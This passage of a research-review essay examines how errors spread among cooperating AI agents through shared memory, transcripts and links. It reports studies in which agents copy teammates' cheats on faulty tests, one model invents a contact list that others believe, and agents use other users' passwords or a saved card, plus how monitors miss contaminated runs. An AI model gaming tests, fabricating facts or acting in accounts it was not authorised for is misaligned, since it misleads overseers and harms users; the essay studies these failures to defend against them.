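Rejecting the cheat helped more. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. The record also shows agents how to cheat, since it includes code that passed a test they had been failing.

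Some of the permission to cheat came from a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat when they could see no teammate's work. But even when Vaid removed both the sentence and the labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record. Adding a chat message in which the cheating teammate endorsed the approach made almost no difference, with 53 of 84 agents cheating.

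#### Models that resisted and warnings that worked

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a model can evidently read such a record without following it. However, this may not be a stable property of one company's models. *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems*, which Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

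Warnings that honest agents added to the shared context also reduced cheating. One message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw one cheater and no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the warning came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated. A note in the record above an honest agent's own code had almost no effect.

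Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so even a planted cheat doesn't always spread.

The effect carried over more strongly through a transcript than through notes. When an agent moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time if it had seen an accepted cheat earlier and 32% of the time if it had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A written handoff may therefore filter out some bad habits, although Vaid tested this on only one kind of task.

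The comparisons are strong evidence that the record affected whether agents cheated, because the agents had the same task and rules and only the record differed. But the 94% figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat at work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task had the same kind of faulty test, and most of the agents used one model.

#### Tone that survives a summary

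Agents can also pick up a manner of speaking. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions. The two discussions in each pair were set up identically, except that the first agent was instructed to be hostile in one and constructive in the other. Later agents read the message they were answering and a running summary of the discussion.

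A standard toxicity classifier, which scores text from 0 to 1, rated every summary below the usual warning level of 0.5. Replies written after these summaries still averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the others. Part of this difference came from the message the agent was answering, but a gap of 0.097 remained when later agents saw only the summary. A summary might say that participants strongly disagree, without repeating any insult, and the next agent would continue the argument.

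Rewriting toxic messages before the system summarised them reduced the gap to 0.0006, while rewriting the finished summaries left it at 0.086. These results are for GPT-4o-mini, an old model. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 0.015 before any rewriting, so its size depends heavily on the model.

### Falsehoods that agents build on

AI Village is a public project in which agents from several companies work together on open-ended goals. While the agents were organising an event, o3, an OpenAI model, invented a contact list of 93 people. According to the project's team, quoted in Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, the other agents agreed that the list existed, the belief spread to all of them, and they wasted more than eight hours.

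Once an agent believed the contacts existed, using them was a sensible way to pursue its own goal, so nobody had to order it to spend time on the list. The invented fact changed what the agents did without changing their instructions.

An agent can keep such a belief even after looking for the list and finding nothing, because it can explain the absence away. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay that draws on AI Village, describes agents that come across a missing piece and invent a plausible explanation. Other agents can then document the invention and base decisions on it. An agent can often check its own log of actions within a session, but after several rounds of summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next agent has nothing to check it against.

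Summaries can also make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made agents rely on the claim less.

A better search tool doesn't fix false facts in memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a memory that lists Alice's graduation year as 2015 when the source gives 2012. The false date is as relevant, new and recent as the true one would be, so even a perfect search will return it as evidence. The paper proposes checking each fact against its source before saving it.

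Models do have some defence against false facts in shared context. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which covers tests of 20 models, reports that models tend to correct false facts that conflict with what they learned in training. An agent might therefore reject a note that Paris is in Spain. This defence helps little with a repair cost or a contact list, because no model learned those in training.

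Monitoring software can easily miss errors caused by contaminated information. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that contamination led to wrong outputs in 15.3% of runs even though the sequence of steps looked normal. In another 40.3%, the agents took unusual steps but still reached the right answer. A monitor that looks for crashes, retries and unusual steps would therefore miss many of the wrong answers and flag correct ones.

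### Information that reaches the wrong person

A true note can also do harm when an agent uses it for a different user. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. In its example, a user asks a hospital's database agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition and gives a wrong answer.

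Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They chose later tasks that GPT-4o completed correctly without the convention in its shared store, then ran the same tasks with the convention added.

| Shared material | Outputs changed by the convention | After cleaning each entry before saving |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for MIMIC-III, a hospital database | 60% | 41% |
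| Memory for eICU, an intensive-care database | 71% | 33% |
| Conversation history in a simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

The conventions included definitions, rules for transforming data, and ways of working. In the Slack tests, one user and the agent agreed that it should ignore messages containing links when counting activity. The agent later ignored those messages for a user who had asked for a count of all messages.

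Cleaning worked well on conversations because a model could remove the sentence that stated the convention. The database agents also saved the code they had written, and the cleaning step didn't change that code. A rounding rule could therefore be removed from the description but remain in the code that the agent copied next time.

Most of the failures would have been hard to notice. Before cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers that looked normal, and the rest produced no answer. On MIMIC-III, 41% produced no answer, which a user would at least notice.

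The rates show how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, misapplied conventions that the researchers had designed to cause trouble, not how often ordinary users create such conventions. Still, the effect is large and occurs without an attacker or an instruction to apply the convention to everyone.

#### Using another person's account

A shared store can expose information far more often than agents misuse it. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested assistants in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. The assistants shared a memory that contained everyone's passwords. The researchers divided the probability of harm into three parts:

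P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse | exposure) × P(change | misuse)

Exposure means another user's password reaches the agent's context. Misuse means the agent acts in that user's account, and change means the account ends up different.

In the main set-up, the memory search returned another user's password for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. The agents usually left these passwords alone, which supports a weak version of the insurer's argument. DeepSeek Flash acted in someone else's account in 0 to 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the notes were worded.

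When the user's own password was missing and the memory presented only someone else's, labeled as the user's record, each of the seven models used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the victim's account in 4 to 15. Putting the user's own password next to the other one cut misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and to none for Claude Sonnet 5. How an agent uses one entry can therefore depend on what else is in the memory.

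Task scores did not reflect all of the harm. In one run, DeepSeek Flash used another user's saved card to buy the earbuds its user wanted, and the run passed all nine automatic checks.

#### Revealing what only some people should know

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, in which the agent reveals information to the wrong colleague. They wrote 265 workplace scenarios in which several people share a system of agents. For each fact, they recorded whether the task required it and which people could see it. For example, a scheduling agent needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

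Leading models often failed to filter out unsuitable information or to limit it to the right people, even though no task required them to reveal anything inappropriate and no user tried to extract secrets. They were more likely to pass on an unsuitable fact if it looked relevant to the task. Adding memory made agents better at choosing suitable facts, but it also increased leaks between users.

### What provenance labels can do

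An obvious fix is to record where each entry came from, which can work very well for questions of ownership. In a test by So and colleagues, two versions of a password note were identical except that one named the owner in the sentence, as in "Earlier session for [name]". Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs.

The effect depended on the form of the label. A tag with the owner's name at the end of the line reduced misuse from 28 of 35 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5. A general instruction to use a password only if it belonged to the user was also weaker than naming the owner in the note. However, agents with owner-named notes completed slightly fewer tasks, 3 to 5 fewer per model, when the memory contained only the user's own passwords.

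A false label undid most of the benefit. When every line named the current user as the owner, agents used the foreign password in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and the format. The insurer should therefore use ordinary code to write the label from the authenticated login, rather than let a model infer it.

Labels are less reliable for preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to other users' preferences, labelled with their source and described as hints without authority. They also told the agents not to apply these preferences, but an audit of failed tasks found that some still did. Agents may treat another person's name as a clearer reason not to use a password than not to adopt a sensible-looking coding style.

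Labels are useful for identifying who wrote an entry, but they are a poor guide to whether it is correct or whether other agents should follow it. As with the misread invoice, an accurate label can accompany a false figure. A store can go wrong without any attacker, as *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out, so defences aimed at attackers don't limit the damage. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats whose source was not hidden.

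### Separate memory for each principal

A stronger measure is to keep each principal's information in a separate store, so that an agent working for one person can't retrieve another's. When So and colleagues tried 54 ways of writing to and searching the shared password memory, all of them exposed some passwords to the wrong user. Only separating the store by user stopped this.

The separation has to work in practice. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service whose rules barred low-trust agents from reading entries that belonged to another group. The service identified the agents correctly but still returned an entry to any agent in the same organisation that supplied the entry's ID. The search function also returned entries from other groups in about 44% of test attempts. The operators fixed direct lookup on 31 May 2026, and none of 36 later attempts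 succeeded. A builder should therefore try to read forbidden entries by every available route, including search and direct lookup.

Keeping agents' data separate also deprives them of useful information. In Gupta and colleagues' scenarios, dividing data between agents reduced violations largely because the agents shared less of everything, and task performance suffered. Hu and colleagues propose a compromise in which agents share general procedures but keep each user's preferences in a store that only that user's agent can search. For example, a shared procedure might include checking the user's preferred payment method, which the agent would look up in that user's store.

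On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks without personal preferences, sharing procedures raised the rate of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over keeping them private. On VitaBench 2.0, which includes preferences, sharing only procedures gave all four models better average results than sharing everything. The gain on Mind2Web disappeared when users already had experience with the same website, so sharing isn't always worth the risk.

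None of this protects the insurer from its own intake agent, because both agents act for the same principal and the payment agent has to read about the claim. Limiting the payment agent to the case file for the current claim would keep one customer's details out of another's payment, but the payment agent would still see a misread invoice or any bad example within the claim.

### Tracking which inputs may shape a plan

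The most ambitious reply to Foster's question is information-flow control, which takes the question literally and uses software to enforce the answer. The software labels each input by source and carries the labels over to anything the agent derives from it. Before the agent acts, the software checks whether inputs with those labels are allowed to influence the action. This is one of the defences that So and colleagues say should accompany clear ownership labels.

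*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* describes a method in which one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text enters its context. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the plan requires.

The payment agent's plan might be to read the repair cost, subtract the excess, check the policy and pay the garage already on record. The case file could then supply a number but couldn't add a step. A line about a new bank account would have no effect, because under this plan the agent never takes the account from the file.

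This helps prevent agents from obeying text they read, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It helps less with the other effects. The file is allowed to supply the repair cost, so €8,400 passes the check. A teammate's code comes from a permitted source, and a rule against using it would also stop agents from building on each other's good work.

There are practical drawbacks too. If an agent summarises ten notes and one came from a stranger, the summary has to carry the stranger's label. In a busy case file, nearly everything could soon have the least trusted label, and a person would have to approve almost every payment. A fixed plan also can't respond to useful surprises, such as a note that the police have found the supposedly stolen car. The insurer would probably do best to apply strict rules to a few important inputs, such as the payee and the account, and leave the agent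 more freedom elsewhere.

### Testing what a shared store can change

The insurer can find out whether a piece of shared content steers an agent by changing the content, keeping everything else the same and comparing the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues put this formally. Let *S* be the store before someone adds an entry and *S*⁺ the store afterwards. *R* selects what the agent reads, and *f* is the agent's behaviour for user *u* and request *x*. The comparison is between

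*f*(*u*, *x*, *R*(*S*)) and *f*(*u*, *x*, *R*(*S*⁺)).

Vaid, Wang, So and their colleagues used versions of the same method when they changed a label, an agent's tone or an owner's name. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals or a judgment about whether the agent "obeyed" anything.

For the case file, the test could work as follows:

1. Take a claim with a known correct outcome, and replace the real payment tool with one that only records requests.
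2. Decide in advance which entries may affect which actions. The invoice total may change the amount but not the payee, and a remark about the customer's mood should change neither.
3. Run the payment agent many times on the unchanged file to see how much its actions vary by chance.
4. Change one entry and run it the same number of times. Replacing a remark with a neutral one of similar length is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the context.
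5. Compare the payee, the amount, the tools used and whether the agent asked for help.

The insurer should repeat this with at least one entry for each of the four effects: a planted instruction, a bad example, a false figure and another customer's details. It should include cases where the right information is missing, since So and colleagues' agents went wrong in those cases. It should also inspect the affected accounts directly, because an agent can pass a task check while acting in the wrong account.

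If none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). It takes about 300 runs without a failure to bring that limit down to 1%. The result applies only to the content, model and instructions that the insurer tested.

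## How coupling affects the spread of errors

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He had in mind cases like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several failures combined in a way nobody had anticipated. He thought two properties made such accidents likely. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another with too little slack for people to intervene before the trouble spreads.

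The concept of complex interaction applies well to agents. A remark about a customer's mood can change how an agent handles an invoice, and no diagram of the system would show that connection.

Perrow's idea of tight coupling applies less directly, because he used the term differently from Parnas or Stevens and colleagues. They were concerned with how much one part depends on the details of another, and Perrow with how much time and room for recovery there is between a failure and its consequences. The insurer's case file is tightly coupled in their sense but loosely coupled in his. The payment agent depends completely on the figure in the file, but the misread €8,400 sits there from Monday to Thursday, and anyone could notice it. If the payment agent ran as soon as a figure appeared, it would depend on the file just as much, but there would be no time to catch the error.

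Builders of agents can loosen tight coupling in ways that operators of a reactor can't, by adding a delay or by stopping the agents and restarting them from a saved state. These measures only help until an agent does something irreversible, such as sending money.

Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can backfire, because they make a system more complex and encourage people to rely on each other's vigilance. Other researchers replied that some organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, have avoided catastrophe for long periods under the conditions he described. The dispute rests mostly on case histories, whereas with AI agents researchers can plant an error and measure how far it spreads.

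### Coupling style and topology

How far an error travels could depend on the style of each link (direct integration, an API call or shared context) and on the topology, meaning which agents can read which others' output. Five agents connected to a manager have the same topology whether they exchange full transcripts or short structured messages.

Most experiments compare topologies. Nagaraja and colleagues' test of shared and separate model calls is one of the few that kept the same team and changed how its agents were linked. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a review of research on why these systems fail, mentions that shared message pools neutralised memory faults, with an advantage of 25%. A shared record can spread mistakes, but it can evidently also help an agent that has lost track of something.

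Tests that compare topologies often vary the coupling style too. In one set of tests described below, the "chain" systems pass documents from one role to the next, while the "mesh" systems put all the agents in a group chat. A difference in their results could come from the number of links or from the way a chat presents information.

### A model of error cascades

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most explicit model of how errors spread. It follows one false claim through a team of agents that work in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it repeats the claim only to reject it.

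Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. The model has three ingredients:

- *β* is the chance that an agent holding the error passes it to a given reader in one round.
- *δ* is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in one round, whether by rethinking, checking a source or forgetting.
- *A* is a table of links, with a 1 wherever agent *i* reads the output of agent *j* and a 0 elsewhere.

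An agent that reads several others can pick up the error from any of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*)),

where the product covers every agent *j* that agent *i* reads. The next round is then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) *f*ᵢ(*t*).

The first term covers agents that already held the error and kept it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

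When the error is still rare, the probabilities are small and their products are smaller still. Ignoring those products leaves a linear rule in which each round multiplies the list of probabilities by (1 − *δ*)*I* + *βA*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Repeated multiplication by a matrix eventually grows or shrinks at a rate set by its largest eigenvalue. Here that rate is 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*), where *ρ*(*A*) is the largest eigenvalue of the link table. An early error therefore grows if

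*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

*ρ*(*A*) is roughly the number of links per agent, with extra weight for agents whose neighbours are also well connected. If every agent reads exactly *k* others, *ρ*(*A*) equals *k*. The condition then means that an error grows if agents pass it on faster than they drop it.

### Five agents, four arrangements

Suppose the insurer has five agents working on a claim, and one of them writes down the wrong repair cost. In each round, an agent has a 10% chance of adopting the wrong figure from any one agent it reads that has it (*β* = 0.1), and an agent that has the wrong figure has a 25% chance of dropping it (*δ* = 0.25). These numbers are invented.

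| Who reads whom | *ρ*(*A*) | *βρ*(*A*) | Growth per round | Early error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | × 0.75 | Dies out |
| Two-way chain | 1.73 | 0.17 | × 0.92 | Dies out |
| Star, with one agent in the middle | 2 | 0.20 | × 0.95 | Dies out |
| Shared store that all five read and write | 4 | 0.40 | × 1.15 | Grows |

In the full model, if each agent starts with a 2% chance of holding the wrong figure, that chance rises to about 7% after ten rounds with the shared store and eventually levels off at about 34%. With the star, it shrinks towards zero, even though the agents are equally careful in both.

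The result depends on *β* being the same for every kind of link, which is doubtful. Agents may not open the shared file in every round, or may trust a note in it less than a message addressed to them. If that halved *β* to 0.05 for the shared file, *βρ*(*A*) would be 0.20, and the error would die out there too. A transcript that repeats the wrong figure three times could instead raise *β*. The style of coupling, which affects *β*, could therefore matter as much as the topology, which determines *ρ*(*A*).

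The one-way chain shows a more serious limit of the condition. Its *ρ*(*A*) is zero whatever the value of *β*, because no agent's output ever comes back to it, so an error can't sustain itself. But an error can still travel from the first agent to the last, and if the last agent makes the payment, a single pass can make that payment wrong. With *β* at 0.92, an error would get through four handoffs at the first attempt about 72% of the time. The condition describes whether an error sustains itself, which matters in long discussions, but in a short pipeline it matters more whether the error reaches the agent that acts.

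### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues tested the model on teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. They planted a random codeword with one agent and counted how many agents' outputs contained it. They then searched for the values of *β* and *δ* that best matched the average spread.

| Topology | *ρ*(*A*) | Fitted *β* | Fitted *δ* | Final share of agents |
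|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| All linked to all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The curves fit closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because each fit adjusts two numbers to match four points. The codeword had no meaning, so agents had no reason to doubt or remove it, which probably explains why the estimates of *δ* were near zero. The experiment measures how readily agents copy text, and real mistakes may spread less easily.

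The chain reached 92% with a *ρ*(*A*) of zero, so the condition failed to flag a case in which nearly every agent ended up with the codeword. The fitted *β* also fell as the number of links rose. An agent in the fully linked team had a 37% chance of copying from each of its four neighbours, which gives an 84% chance of copying the codeword if all four hold it. That is not far from the 92% for an agent in the chain, which has only one neighbour to copy from. An agent may have limited attention, which is divided further as links are added. If so, a builder can't work out the effect of a new link by changing *ρ*(*A*) and leaving *β* alone, as in the invented case.

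Two more realistic tests used six popular toolkits for building teams of agents. In the first, the researchers gave the entry agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. All the agents adopted the notice in five of the toolkits, and 89% did in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

The second test used planted errors presented as credible instructions. Two of the toolkits, CrewAI and LangGraph, arrange their agents in a star, but the fitted *β* was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph. The error got into 42% of CrewAI's final results and nearly 100% of LangGraph's. Topology therefore doesn't explain the difference. In CrewAI, a manager issues directives and combines the answers, while in LangGraph, a supervisor picks one worker at a time and updates a shared state. The test didn't isolate which of these details mattered.

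Another comparison kept the links between agents fixed but filtered their messages. Software split each message into separate claims and blocked those that contradicted confirmed facts. In the LangGraph team, the lightest filter setting cut the fitted *β* from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final spread from 80% to 18%. The condition for growth still held, with *βρ*(*A*) at 0.12 and *δ* at zero, but the error grew too slowly to spread far in the task's fixed number of rounds.

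Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic for early analysis and not a calibrated predictor of risk, and that seems right. The condition helps explain why loops and hubs matter, but a builder who computed *ρ*(*A*) for a real system would learn little without measuring *β* and *δ* there too.

### Where the error starts

In a star network, an error spreads much further if it starts with the manager at the center than with a worker at the edge. Xie and colleagues found that every agent adopted an error planted with the manager, while 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph adopted one planted with a worker.

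The model predicts the direction of the difference correctly but underestimates its size. In a star of four agents, it predicts that an error starting in the middle gets 1.7 times the early boost of one starting at the edge, but the measured ratios were 6 and 10. This is likely because the model uses a single *β* for both directions. A worker is supposed to follow a manager's instructions, while a manager can weigh a worker's report against others or ignore it. The old distinction between control and data would then correspond to two different values of *β* on the same link.

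Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, offer a finer-grained model that allows for this. They run a task twice, once normally and once with an error added, and have another language model score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these pairs they estimate how errors in other agents' output change what each agent reads, and how that agent responds, since it may adopt, revise or reject an error. *β* merges these two effects, although a builder can fix the first by changing what a link carries and the second by changing the agent's prompt or model.

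The model then adds up the effects along every path from the source of the error to the final answer. This works for a one-way chain, where *ρ*(*A*) is zero, because the sum has a finite number of terms. In tests on six ways of organising a team, using three models from the Qwen family, the predicted ranking of conditions by how strongly errors propagated had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. The estimates also helped to decide where to intervene. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent that the method picked out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, while using 16% more text.

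The drawback is that someone has to run the system many times with planted errors, and repeat at least some of those runs after changing an agent. The insurer could do this for the few agents that handle the steps between an invoice and a payment.

### The scaling study and its factor of 17

The most striking number on this subject comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Researchers at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

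- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised agents work under an orchestrator, which checks and combines what they produce.
- Decentralised agents debate with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all nine are now well behind the leading models. An earlier version of the paper covered four benchmarks: web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and office tasks. The latest version adds software engineering and command-line work, bringing the total to 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

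The main result is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised agents only 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed more than half its tasks. More generally, Banu (2026) proves in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* that *n* unlinked agents with independent errors can multiply the failure rate by at most *n*, and the teams in the main experiments had no more than four agents.

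The latest version clarifies that 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor. It estimates how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced while working. A separate "task-level" factor, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3, divides a team's failure rate by the single agent's. The last column below makes the same comparison using success rates averaged over all the benchmarks.

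| Team | Trace-level factor | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

By this measure, independent teams did somewhat worse on average than a single agent, and the rest did about the same, but results varied widely between tasks. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions in parallel, and 50% worse on planning in Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before.

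The trace-level factor's main effect on performance was also not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. Because they measured one value for each kind of team and applied it to every benchmark, the factor's effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between those kinds of team.

The factor is a poor measure of how errors spread between agents. Independent agents can't pass errors to each other because none of them reads another's work, and their mistakes go into the combined answer unchecked. The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 therefore mostly reflects missing checks, and it doesn't support the idea that more links spread more errors.

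### Why fewer links can mean fewer corrections

Links between agents can carry both errors and corrections. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which dense networks spread errors quickly, while sparse ones limit the spread but make it harder for the group to correct itself. The paper presents this as part of a conceptual framework and doesn't measure it.

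A small change to the cascade model shows when each effect wins. Suppose each agent reads *k* others. It drops an error by itself with probability *δ*₀, and each neighbour that has the right figure talks it out of the error with a small probability *c*. While the error is rare, nearly all the neighbours have the right figure, so the condition for growth becomes approximately

*βk* > *δ*₀ + *ck*.

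The effect of adding links depends on whether agents adopt errors or corrections more readily. If they adopt errors more readily (*β* > *c*), each extra link makes the error more likely to grow. If they adopt corrections more readily, each extra link makes the error die out sooner, and cutting links lets it last longer.

That probably depends on the content. Anyone who redoes a wrong sum can easily refute it, so *c* should be high. The misread invoice is harder to refute, because a colleague who hasn't seen the original can't tell that €8,400 is wrong. Cheating clearly spread easily in Vaid's networks, where agents with a cheating neighbour were far more likely to cheat.

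Kim and colleagues found some evidence that checking reduces errors. Teams in which other agents or an orchestrator checked each agent's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where answers are numbers that another agent can verify. Fewer errors didn't lead to more completed tasks on average, probably because the budget was fixed and every message used some of it.

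Links between agents can also cause new errors. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar coordination failures affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had both kinds of link. Hybrid teams were also the only ones in which small numerical mistakes, such as rounding errors, built up more than with a single agent. This fits Perrow's warning about safety devices that add complexity, since a second channel gives agents another chance to catch a mistake but also another version of the facts to reconcile.

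The timing of a correction also matters. Xie and colleagues found that the amount of wrong material accumulated before a correction rose from 1 round's worth when the correction came at step 2 to 3.9 rounds' worth when it came at step 6. This result is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that agents resist correction more as time passes. But whoever corrects the repair cost on Thursday may also have to correct the summary, the fraud score and the customer letter that other agents based on it.

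### Communication that makes answers alike

Having one agent check another's work only helps if the checker might reach a different answer. Suppose five agents read an invoice and each gets the amount right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If four of them adopt the first one's answer, the majority is right 80% of the time, which is no better than a single agent.

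*BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026) tested whether communication pushes agents towards the same answer. Five copies of GPT-4o, each with a different persona, such as an activist or a traditionalist, judged gender stereotypes about occupations over ten rounds by assigning probabilities to five categories. From the fifth round on, each agent also saw its own earlier answer, the average of the others' answers, and a suggested weighting of the two.

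The measure is how much an agent's answer changed from one round to the next with communication, divided by how much it changed without communication. A ratio below 1 means that communication made the answers more stable.

| Condition | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, communicating | GPT-4o | 0.80 |
| Five agents, messages switched off | GPT-4o | 0.98 |
| Five agents, irrelevant encyclopedia text instead of messages | GPT-4o | 1.08 |
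| Three agents, communicating | GPT-4o | 1.14 |
| Five agents, communicating | Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.39 |
| Five agents, communicating | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.03 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the messages had an effect that extra text alone doesn't explain. The size of the effect is less certain, because the messages also reminded each agent of its own previous answer, which could make it more consistent even if it ignored the other agents. Liu accepts this and treats the 20% reduction as an upper limit on the other agents' influence.

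The ratio also tracks each agent's movement rather than agreement between agents. A separate comparison on a smaller sample measured agreement directly. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, the similarity of the agents' answers was above 0.97 with communication and between 0.55 and 0.81 without it.

The effect seemed to reverse with three agents, and also when agents judged images. Liu suggests that two neighbours give a weaker signal than four. But the three-agent results have no confidence intervals, and group size was confounded with message length, so small groups are worth testing but it is too early to prefer them.

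The differences between models are large but hard to interpret. The DeepSeek agents had to answer in a rigid format with their reasoning turned off, and they seem to have copied the format and numbers they were shown. The Qwen result comes from only ten runs. A builder who switches models should still expect the pull towards agreement to change.

The effect faded as soon as the other agents' answers left the prompt. When the software instead refreshed those answers in every round, the agents' answers had almost stopped changing by the tenth. This suggests a simple precaution for the insurer: having each agent record its reading of the invoice before it sees anyone else's. The experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show whether agreement made the agents more or less accurate.

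### Shared mistakes without a link

Unconnected agents can also fail together if they run on the same model, because they have the same training and may make the same mistakes. The insurer could remove every shared file and message, bringing *ρ*(*A*) to zero, and still get the same wrong amount from both agents.

If two agents each misread 5% of invoices and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of invoices. If the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, the figure is *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the individual error rate. With *r* at 0.5, both are wrong on 2.6% of invoices, about ten times as many. The second agent then catches nearly half of the first one's mistakes, rather than the 95% the insurer might have expected.

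Bisconti and colleagues raise the same concern about supervisors. A supervising agent that runs on a similar model to the agents it oversees may inherit their biases, and several such supervisors may fail at once. They argue for using different kinds of oversight signal instead of just adding more layers. They infer this from how the models are built, so a builder would still have to measure how strongly the errors of particular models correlate.

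Shared training and links between agents can also reinforce each other. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) looked at chains and other arrangements in which every agent ran on the same model. It reports that for all the models tested, the last agent's output was significantly more biased than the first's, although the agents in between had different roles, such as doctor, lawyer and engineer. Assigning different roles to the same model evidently didn't provide enough independent judgement to cancel the bias.

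Using different models is the obvious way to limit the spread of errors, but it can reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points above such teams, mostly because of their stronger member. A weaker model may still be worth using as a checker if it makes different mistakes, but not to do an equal share of the work.

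The insurer can compare candidate checkers on a few hundred old invoices whose amounts it knows. It would run each one alone on all of them and count how often it is wrong on the invoices that the intake agent misread. A checker that is wrong on 10% of invoices overall but rarely on the misread ones would catch more of the agent's errors than a checker that is wrong on 3% overall but on nearly all of the misread ones.

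## Who can see, trace and cut each kind of link

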